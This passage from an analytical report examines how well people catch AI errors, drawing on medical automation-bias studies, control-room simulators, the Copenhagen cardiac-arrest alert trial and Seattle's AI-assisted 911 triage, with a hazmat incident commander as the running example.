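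This treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a missed system error does k times as much harm as a needless override, the check reduces total harm when ked is greater than (1 − e)f. For the 1% system, k must be at least 4. That could easily be true at a spill if the system's typical mistake leaves people in the gas, while the commander's typical needless override only moves them further than necessary. But if the commander tends to cancel warnings that people need, a needless override may be the worse mistake. If it does three times as much harm as a missed error, the check does slightly more harm than good even for the 10% system.

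The model also assumes that whoever catches a mistake knows the right answer, but a commander may realise that a choking gas can't be argon and still not know what it is. It leaves out the time checking takes, and it holds d and f constant when the system improves, which is doubtful. Finally, it compares the pair with the system alone. US rules put a commander in charge anyway, so a fire service may care more about whether a commander does better with the system than without it.

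### Experiments that compare people, AI and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes both comparisons in a review that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. The review expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

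Overall, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the review shows the difference clearly, because the AI was equally accurate in both tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
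| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the birds, the AI alone made 27 mistakes per 100 images, and the person and AI together made 10. People must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes, and more if they also overrode some right answers. With the hotel reviews, the AI alone made 27 mistakes per 100 and the pair made 31, so people introduced more mistakes than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

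Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, so the result might not apply to language models. In October 2026, the same team published an update that covers only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read the studies, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

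The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experimenters tested the AI alone. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. The agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. But two almost entirely separate sets of studies both show a shortfall, so old technology is unlikely to explain it.

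The updated analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the 2024 review included just three experiments in which researchers fixed such a division in advance.

### What physicians did with wrong advice

Few experimenters report d and f, but a study of skin diseases comes close. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then could change their answer after seeing one from CORA, a system that retrieves and cites medical documents. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

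The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The physicians gave the right final answer in 31 of those 92, so d was about 34%. When CORA was right, the physicians gave a wrong final answer in 67 of 644 decisions, so f was about 10%. In most of those 67, they had kept their own wrong answer after seeing CORA's right one.

As a result, the physicians were wrong 17.4% of the time with CORA, compared with 29.2% alone. CORA's answers without any physician would have been wrong 12.5% of the time, so the physicians' checking did not improve on them. With these values of d and f, a human check lowers the error rate only if the system is wrong in more than about 24% of cases.

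Citations seemed to make a large difference to whether physicians caught CORA's mistakes. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who thought that none of the citations supported CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought that at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the citations were not randomly assigned, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. But the same thing could happen with a hazmat assistant that quotes the ERG. If the system has the wrong chemical, it can accurately quote the page for that chemical, and a commander who checks only the quotation will miss the error.

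*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers deliberately inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

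Since these averages cover all six cases, the damage in the three with wrong advice was probably about twice as large. That would mean physicians still got the right diagnosis in roughly 62% of those cases. Some may never have looked at the advice, so this doesn't show that they caught 62% of the errors. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. There was no untrained group to show whether the training helped, but wrong advice still made the trained physicians' diagnoses worse.

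Such tests are still needed with newer models, because people's responses to errors matter even if errors become rarer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Accuracy cues beside the model's recommendations raised scores by 7.6 percentage points, so the interface can affect how well people check.

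### Trials in which AI reduced errors

Early results with language models were disappointing. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself.

*From Tool to Teammate* reports a later randomised trial of a version of GPT customised to work with clinicians. Clinicians scored 9.9 percentage points higher than with conventional resources if they saw the AI's opinion first, and 6.8 points higher if they gave their own first. The difference between the two orders was not significant. This is weak evidence against the idea that people check better when they commit to an answer beforehand. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes in a review of these trials that even with this customised system, the clinicians did not clearly beat the AI alone.

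In the largest trial in live care, the AI checked the person rather than the other way round. For *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers are practitioners with a three-year diploma, and they often have no senior colleague to ask. AI Consult used GPT-4o to read their notes during the visit and raised a red alert if something looked wrong or harmful.

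Officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Among the 9,347 patients in the main analysis, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits to the same network, had linked an almost identical tool to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. Serious harm is rare in primary care, so even a useful reduction in errors may not show up in patients' health after two weeks.

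An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It rated 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but the officers rejected 23.2% outright. Even if those 232 rejected pieces included all 82 that the panel rated lower, the other 150 were good advice. The officers therefore rejected at least 16% of the good advice, far more than the 2% in the table. The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions about the advice unjustified, including many cases in which they had followed only part of it.

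The officers may have had reasons that didn't appear in the notes, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test. But good advice doesn't help when people ignore it, which was also a problem in a Copenhagen trial of alerts for emergency dispatchers.

Wrong AI predictions misled pathologists far less often than they misled the physicians in Pakistan. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial of lung tissue diagnosis in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. The researchers counted only 12 readings in which adopting a wrong prediction caused harm. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they might have got some of those readings wrong without AI too.

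### Why people follow a machine that is wrong

Automation bias takes two forms. People can follow a machine's wrong advice, as when a commander accepts the wrong guide. They can also miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when a commander stops watching the vapour because the gas detector hasn't sounded.

People can miss a machine's mistakes without being lazy or gullible. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, in which Parasuraman and Manzey explained the problem through limited attention. Someone who has checked a tool a hundred times without finding a mistake will reasonably spend less effort on the next check, and will have little chance of noticing if the tool is wrong that time.

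People may catch a smaller share of a system's mistakes (d) as the system gets better. In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises, recruiters with better AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Suppose an upgrade halves a system's error rate from 10% to 5%, but the person now catches only 20% of its mistakes instead of 50%. If the person still wrongly changes 2% of its correct answers (f), the pair's error rate falls only from 6.8% to 5.9%, so a fire service that paid for the upgrade would see little of the benefit.

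Expertise helps, though less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. In fact the experimenters chose them, making the first 10 correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

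| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a test with only correct advice would not have shown the value of experience. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. A rating on a scale leaves room for doubt, so it may be easier to sway than a diagnosis with clear signs in the tissue. That could be one reason the lung pathologists did so much better.

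Experts may also gain the least from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased lists removed much of the gain. The people such a tool could help most are therefore often the least able to check it, and at a chemical spill they probably include most incident commanders.

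Explanations don't reliably help people spot errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which clinicians who received systematically biased predictions were right 61.7% of the time. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The 2026 meta-analysis linked explanations to better performance overall, but explanations that are useful when the AI is right can still fail to reveal its errors.

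The evidence that time pressure causes automation bias is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%, with and without time pressure. They changed their answer to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. These harmful changes occurred in about 7% of assessments both with and without time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further off under time pressure.

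The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the share of wrong suggestions that misled the experts must have been higher. It is also unclear how well an experimental time limit reproduces the pressure of a real incident, with people coughing and constant radio calls.

### Control rooms and the ironies of automation

The chemical industry worried about human checks long before it had language models. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation" in industrial plants. Engineers automate a job partly because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator to handle whatever they couldn't automate, which usually means the hardest situations. The operator also has to monitor a machine that the company installed to do the job better than the operator could, and people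 are bad at watching for rare events for long.

Operators have little to do while the automation works, so they gradually lose skill. If it fails, they suddenly need more skill than before, because something unusual has gone wrong. The Three Mile Island operators and the Uber safety driver both had jobs of this kind.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, studied how operators respond to alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed data from 87. The first of four groups had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had prioritised alarms and paper procedures, the third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had the same tools as the third plus an AI assistant. The assistant detected faults early, explained what might happen and gave recovery steps suited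 to the plant's current state.

Each participant dealt with a failed pressure controller, a failed nitrogen supply and an overheating reactor that set off a flood of alarms. In the two simpler scenarios, the group with the assistant reacted and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures alone, and had fewer alarms. The share of participants who failed to bring the plant under control did not differ significantly between the groups. The assistant made almost no measurable difference in the alarm flood, where an operator would seem to need help most.

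Prioritising the alarms did reduce failures in the flood, but the evidence is fairly weak because the p-value was 0.034 and the researchers ran about 30 statistical tests in that comparison. Still, a simpler tool that only sets what is shown first may help when an adviser doesn't.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) used the same simulator in an earlier report, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. They found that the assistant lowered perceived workload and improved awareness of the situation among 47 participants. They also describe an experiment with 32 graduate students in which decision support for nuclear plant operators cut both errors and decision time by 25%.

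These experiments show that good advice helps inexperienced people in a control room, at least in simple cases. They don't provide a value for d, because nobody deliberately gave the participants wrong advice. If the assistant at the formaldehyde plant had named the wrong valve as the cause, the participants' faster reactions might have been a disadvantage.

### Does using AI weaken the skill to check it?

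The best-known evidence that people lose skill when they use AI comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after Polish clinics introduced it. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that may turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

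Doctors who had become used to the AI found a fifth fewer cases when they worked without it, but the study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the drop. The researchers compared different patients before and after the AI was introduced. They adjusted for age and sex, but something else at the clinics may also have changed.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

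| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between individual doctors, so there was no clear sign of lasting learning either. For both groups, the margin of error excludes a drop as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies counted different things. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so their individual results are very uncertain.

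The effect may also depend on when people start using AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study compared only six doctors. Together, these studies show that loss of skill is possible but not inevitable.

A colonoscopist who stops using AI can practise again the next morning, but hazmat crews get few real incidents. If an assistant does the lookups in training as well, a new officer might never become quick with the ERG, and nobody would notice until the system failed.

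### Where checks worked, and what a commander would have

People checked AI well when they could see the evidence. The lung pathologists had the tissue in front of them, and the people who classified birds could look at the picture. A commander who can read the placard is in a similar position. Finding UN 1005 in the ERG takes perhaps a minute and shows whether the system's distance is right. If the commander catches 95% of wrong distances this way and mistakenly changes 0.5% of the right ones, the check lowers the error rate of any system that is wrong more than about 0.5% of the time. This requires the commander to open the book rather than rely on the system's quotation from it.

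It also helped when people were better at the task than the AI. Commanders usually know the streets better than the system does, but not the chemistry, so they may catch an evacuation route through a blocked underpass but miss a wrong chemical in the same recommendation.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups that mixed people and AI did better than either alone because their different errors tended to cancel out. The researchers combined separate diagnoses, which is not the same as asking someone to approve an AI's answer. A chemist on the phone could give a separate judgement about a spill, provided the crew describes what it can see before mentioning the system's guess.

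Most of the clinicians in these studies had other advantages over a commander. Radiologists and pathologists make the same kind of judgement many times a week, while a commander may see one large ammonia leak in a career. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, or about twelve and a half minutes each, and ammonia from the overturned truck could cross the whole downwind zone in less time.

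Human checking is weakest when nobody knows what has leaked. Suppose the system has only a few symptoms and a partly read placard to work from, and names the wrong chemical 40% of the time. If the commander catches 20% of those mistakes and wrongly rejects 10% of the right answers, together they are still wrong in 38% of incidents. More careful checking would help a little, but a gas reading or a call to the shipper would help the crew far more.

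## What happened when AI listened to emergency calls?

Many experiments on human checking used written cases or simulators, but emergency services have also tried AI on live calls. Cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping, suits such a test well. A dispatcher who recognises it can send the right crew and coach the caller through chest compressions until they arrive. Researchers can later use medical records to confirm which patients had an arrest and count the mistakes made by both the dispatcher and the AI.

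### The Copenhagen trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service from September 2018 to December 2019. The service takes about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Its dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training in handling calls.

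A machine learning model analysed the conversation and, every second, recalculated the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. If the probability passed a fixed threshold, the model flagged the call. Flagged calls were randomly assigned to either show the dispatcher an alert on the main screen or have the software record the alert without showing it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert. If they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

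| Stage | Calls |
| --- | --- |
| The service received | 226,130 |
| The model processed | 169,049 |
| The model flagged | 5,847 |
| Researchers randomised | 5,242 |
| Researchers analysed as confirmed arrests | 654 |

The model missed a quarter of the calls because its servers were too small. Most of the calls the researchers excluded after randomisation were false alerts, which they identified by checking the national cardiac arrest registry. They also excluded repeat calls about the same patient and calls in which someone had already started resuscitation.

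The alerts made almost no difference to what the dispatchers did:

| | With alert (318 arrests) | Without alert (336 arrests) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Average time to those instructions | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

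None of these differences was statistically significant. Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it on average, compared with 22 seconds when the alert was hidden. Showing dispatchers the alert therefore hardly reduced the model's lead of about 20 seconds.

### Why were only 18% of the alerts right?

Blomberg and colleagues also compared the model with the dispatchers on all 169,049 calls it processed, using three standard measures. Sensitivity is the share of real cardiac arrests that the model or the dispatchers recognise. Specificity is the share of other calls that they do not label as arrests. Positive predictive value is the share of suspected arrests that are real.

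| | Dispatchers | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The difference between 77.5% here and 93.1% in the trial does not measure the benefit of the alerts, because the two figures cover different calls. The 77.5% refers to all 1,110 arrests in the processed calls, including those the model missed. The 93.1% refers only to arrests the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without any help. Arrests that are easy for software to recognise are probably often easy for people too.

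A specificity of 97.4% sounds excellent, yet more than four alerts in five were false. The reason is that cardiac arrests are rare among emergency calls. The 1,110 arrests made up 0.66% of the calls, or about one in 152. The model's results follow from that:

- It flagged 85.0% of the 1,110 arrests, which is about 944 calls.
- It also flagged 2.6% of the 167,939 other calls, which is about 4,366.
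- The share of alerts that were right is therefore 944 ÷ (944 + 4,366), or 17.8%.

In general, if s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of calls that are real arrests:

positive predictive value = sp ÷ [sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)]

The count in the trial is close to this, with 4,283 false alerts among the 5,242 randomised calls. If one call in ten had been a cardiac arrest, 78% of the same model's alerts would have been right. At the actual rate of cardiac arrests, the model would have needed a specificity of about 99.4% for half of its alerts to be right.

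The problem would be worse for chemical leaks, which are much rarer than cardiac arrests. If one emergency call in 10,000 involved a dangerous gas, a leak detector with the same sensitivity and specificity as the Copenhagen model would be right in about one of every 300 alerts. It would do much better if it ran only on calls in which someone had already mentioned a smell, a cloud or a tanker, because those calls are more likely to involve a real leak. But then it wouldn't help when callers leave those details out.

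False alarms also differ in their effects. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent the full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more patients who did not need it, about 28 for each extra arrest. The remaining 2,764 false alerts would have changed nothing, because those patients got the full response anyway.

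Those 1,519 responses would have raised the number of emergency ambulance dispatches by only 2.7%. A city with spare ambulances might well accept that increase to recognise 54 more arrests and many others 20 seconds earlier, but in a city already short of ambulances, some of the extra trips would make other patients wait.

### Why didn't the alerts help?

Dispatchers failed to recognise 22 cardiac arrests even though the model had alerted them, and the trial doesn't report why. Blomberg and colleagues mainly blame the dispatchers' reluctance to follow the alerts, and in hindsight would have given them more training, but several other explanations also fit the results.

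Without alerts, dispatchers missed only 32 of the 336 arrests, so even if they had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by at most 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had planned the trial around a difference of 10 points. They took that figure from an earlier study comparing the model with dispatchers, but the gap between the two was much smaller among the calls analyzed in the trial.

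The trial was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. The observed gain was 2.6 percentage points, and a standard calculation from the published counts gives a margin of error from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. Even if the alerts had prevented half of the dispatchers' misses, a trial of this size would have had only about a two-in-three chance of producing a statistically significant result. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true gain of 2.6 points, researchers would need about 1,750 cardiac arrests in each group. Enrolling both groups in Copenhagen would have taken roughly seven years at the trial's pace.

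False alarms probably made the alerts less convincing, but they can hardly have overwhelmed dispatchers, who saw 2,581 alerts in 16 months. That is about five a day across the whole centre, and about four of those five were false. A dispatcher who has just heard that the patient is talking has good reason to doubt an alert that is usually wrong, but the same doubt also delays action when the alert is right. Such doubt is almost the opposite of automation bias, and more training would not necessarily help unless it taught dispatchers which alerts to believe.

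The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so they may have learned from the model's earlier alerts what to listen for. That would have improved their performance on calls without alerts and made the difference between the two groups look smaller.

Dispatchers in both groups recognised about nine in ten arrests but started instructions for chest compressions in fewer than two-thirds. More than a quarter of arrests were therefore recognised but not followed by instructions, a larger share than went unrecognised, and an earlier alert would not have solved that problem. Some callers could not reach the patient, and others may have been unable or unwilling to help. The trial did not test whether alerts improved survival.

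The model's sensitivity and specificity on live calls were nearly identical to those in the earlier study of recorded calls (84.1% and 97.3%). This is encouraging, because software often does worse on new data. However, the tests on recordings were a poor guide to how the model would affect dispatchers.

### Seattle used AI to send callers elsewhere

Corti, a company based in Denmark, supplied the technology in the Danish research. It also works with the Seattle Fire Department, which answers the city's 911 medical calls. The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, is a co-author of the Copenhagen trial. In Seattle, the live alerts flag callers who may not need an ambulance right away, rather than possible cardiac arrests.

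*Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), a Seattle Times investigation, made the practice widely known. Corti's system analyses every medical call. If it identifies a problem as minor, a message on the dispatcher's screen suggests transferring the caller to a nurse line in Texas. American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the line. Its nurses can give advice, connect the caller with a doctor online, send a car to take them to a clinic, or order an ambulance.

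The order of events matters for judging what the AI may have caused:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 | The department and Corti sign a data-sharing agreement, and a city technology officer warns of possible bias |
| 2022 | The department starts transferring callers to the nurse line |
| December 2023 | Corti's live prompts begin |
| June 2026 | The Seattle Times reports on the prompts |
| September 2026 | A city council committee questions fire officials |
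| November 2026 | The 2019 warning becomes news |

Before the live prompts, the department used Corti's AI to check completed calls. Staff can review only a small share of these, while software can quickly check many more for missed questions. A mistake in this review comes too late to affect the patient on the phone, but a live prompt can change the help the patient gets.

A wrong prompt in Seattle is also more dangerous than a wrong alert in Copenhagen. The Copenhagen alert suggests sending more help, so a dispatcher who follows a false one sends an ambulance on an unnecessary trip. Because the Seattle prompt suggests sending less help, following a wrong one may leave a person who needs an ambulance waiting hours for it. It is therefore much more important that the dispatcher can catch the mistake in Seattle.

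Corti and the department both stress that the dispatcher decides. Assistant chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that dispatchers have "the ultimate authority" and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. At the council committee, Rob Saka welcomed this and, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026), wanted people to stay in the loop from end to end. The right to ignore a prompt is worth having, but we can't tell from it how often dispatchers ignore prompts or whether they do so in the right cases.

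### Did the prompts change what dispatchers did?

In Corti's 2024 press release, Sayre credited the prompts with a 50% increase in calls to the nurse line. In May 2026, a department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32%. If the prompts caused the whole increase, they accounted for about a quarter of the transfers after the change (32 out of every 132). That would be a much larger effect on dispatchers than in Copenhagen.

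This is uncertain because the figure compares two periods rather than two randomised groups, and call volumes or the department's policies may have changed between them. But the department can't easily cite the increase as evidence that the AI works while also citing the dispatcher's authority as proof that the AI has little influence. If the prompts changed a quarter of the transfers, their accuracy matters a great deal.

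Seattle's dispatchers may have good reasons to be more receptive. It is often hard to judge whether a minor complaint belongs on a nurse line, and a transfer eases the load on a service that fire chief Harold Scoggins describes as short of units. The signs of cardiac arrest are more distinctive, so a prompt adds less. A tired dispatcher with calls waiting might also welcome a suggestion that ends the call sooner.

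A rise in transfers is a poor measure of success because a caller with a mild rash counts the same as a caller with an overlooked heart attack. A better measure would be how many callers transferred after a prompt later turned out to need an emergency ambulance, compared with callers whom dispatchers transferred without one.

Sayre had hoped the prompts would lead dispatchers to use the nurse line at similar rates, but this did not happen, according to a report on a 2025 symposium where Sayre spoke. Sayre still told the symposium that the department had "validated" the system and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls. The public evidence doesn't support that step, because the prompts missed one of their stated aims and the department had no figures to share on whether patients were better or worse off.

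### What happened to Pamela Hogan?

The most serious allegation about the nurse line concerns Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old who called 911 in 2022. After she was transferred to the nurse line, she waited more than ten hours for an ambulance and called 911 back several times. She died without receiving care, according to a lawsuit her estate brought against the city and AMR. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that AMR settled the suit in summer 2026.

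That transfer happened before Corti's live prompts began in December 2023, so the case is evidence about the nurse line, not the prompts. When the department opened the line in 2022, it changed AMR's contract so that ambulances the nurses ordered no longer had to meet the city's arrival times. AMR normally faced penalties for slow ambulances, but the new terms allowed a ten-hour wait.

The case is still relevant to the AI because the prompts send more people into the same arrangement. A prompt that would be harmless if an ambulance could arrive within minutes could be dangerous if the nurse's ambulance takes hours. Neither the newspaper investigation nor the account of the council hearing links a prompt to a patient's injury or death, but the city would have had trouble noticing such a link because it did not track how long these patients waited.

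Scoggins told the committee that tracking was up to AMR and that the calls were "now out of our system". Bob Kettle, who chairs the committee, pointed out that the city therefore could not know whether Hogan's wait was unusual. He wants the city to track the waits and consider setting time limits, as some other cities with nurse lines do. That would require AMR's agreement, and AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025.

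In September 2026, officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the AI program but gave no details. The evaluators would need the department's records of the prompts, including those that dispatchers ignored, and AMR's records of what happened after the transfers. With only the department's data, they could tell whether dispatchers follow the prompts but not how long patients waited after being transferred.

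### The warning from 2019

In a 2019 memo, a technology officer in the city government warned the department about possible harm from the plan to experiment with AI on medical calls. The officer knew of research in which AI reproduced or worsened racial and gender biases, and worried about the effect on life-or-death decisions. Among other things, the officer recommended that the department plan to share details with the public. According to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), the recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere".

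According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), the memo also mentioned accents and disabilities, and experts have called on the department to suspend the AI until a public evaluation is complete. Scoggins told the council that the prompts depend on the caller's words, pace and tone. Someone with a speech disability may speak slowly even in great distress, and a caller with a serious problem may sound calm. Speech recognition errors could add to these problems if the software misunderstands some accents more often than others.

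The memo predicted a risk without testing Corti's prompts, so it is not evidence that they treat any group unfairly. To find out whether they do, the department would have to compare how often the prompts are wrong for different groups of callers. A citywide average could look good even if the prompts were often wrong for a small group, such as callers who speak through an interpreter.

Callers could not raise the issue themselves because nobody told them about the AI. As of June 2026, the department's website had no notice about it, and the city had not reviewed the prompts under its surveillance ordinance, which covers technologies that analyse people in ways likely to raise social justice concerns. The law professor Ryan Calo told Beekman that a person wrongly sent outside the 911 system has a right to know how it happened. Bill Schrier, a former head of the city's information technology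 department, expects AI triage to become widespread because it will improve the service.

### What did the city's 2026 assessment cover?

Seattle Fire Department has since published its *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment*, dated 31 August, for a different Corti tool. Corti Assistant is an app that transcribes conversations between paramedics and patients at the scene, and the department planned to test it for at least six months from August. The assessment doesn't discuss the nurse-line prompts, so it can't serve as a safety review of them.

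The app has more safeguards than the prompts appear to have. Crews tell patients about the transcription, and patients can refuse it. The paramedic still takes notes, which remain the authoritative record, and corrects the transcript before a language model picks out the medical details. The paramedic then checks these details and copies them into the patient's record by hand.

The assessment counts the two reviews as two human checks, but if the same paramedic does both, a drug name misheard at the scene could go uncorrected in both. The city's form has a question about metrics, but the answer lists none and states only that Corti and the department will work together on any analysis.

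Still, the app got a public assessment around the time its trial was due to start. The prompts, which can affect how soon an ambulance comes, ran for more than two years before the public heard about them. Lombard has promised the department will be open about its use of AI from now on.

### How common is AI in emergency call centres?

Like Seattle, the nearby Washington counties of Snohomish and Kitsap use AI for calls. Their 911 agencies recently began using AI agents to answer non-emergency lines, and Snohomish also uses an AI assistant for emergency calls.

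Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres nationwide are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on answers from 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure could include centres still comparing products as well as those that run prompts on every call, so the share with AI on live emergency calls must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. The respondents were also individuals, several of whom may work at the same centre.

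A day later, SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) reported a higher figure, two-thirds, from research by the professional association APCO International and RapidSOS, the company whose platform now carries Norfolk Southern's train lists. The two articles probably describe the same survey, because they list the same priorities. If so, the difference between 42% and two-thirds may come from centres that are interested but have not started. RapidSOS sells technology to 911 centres, which is a reason to check the survey's exact question before repeating the larger number.

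In an earlier survey reported in Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, a quarter of the centres that had adopted AI used it for live transcription and 19% for translation, while 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants. Yet when asked what would relieve their workload most, 49% of respondents chose automated triage, second only to translation at 55%. More centres may therefore adopt prompts like Seattle's.

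The 740 professionals in the December 2026 survey want AI to start with routine work: transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. They broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers. Seattle hasn't replaced its dispatchers either. The concern there is how much a prompt influences them, which this agreement doesn't address.

Starting with non-emergency calls makes sense because most mistakes there should do less harm. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, lists reductions in these calls of up to 40% at Jeffcom 911 and 36% on average at a centre in Monterey County. That could free staff to answer emergencies. But a lower volume doesn't show that callers got the help they needed, and some emergencies are reported on the non-emergency line. Someone who notices a strange smell near a cold store may well ring that number, and if an AI agent took a message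 for the next working day, the response to an ammonia leak could be delayed.

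## How should the work be divided between expert and machine?

In Copenhagen and Seattle, software suggested a decision during the call, and a dispatcher accepted or ignored it. Software can instead just look things up, check a decision the expert has already made, or act by itself while the expert watches.

### Four arrangements

The table compares the arrangements for a chemical leak. The times are rough estimates, not measurements.

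| Arrangement | What the expert must know | How long a proper check takes | How it usually fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine retrieves, expert decides | What is leaking, from what container, and how to read an ERG entry | About a minute | The system quotes the right page for the wrong substance |
| Machine recommends, expert approves | Enough to work out the answer independently | Often as long as doing the task | The expert approves without checking |
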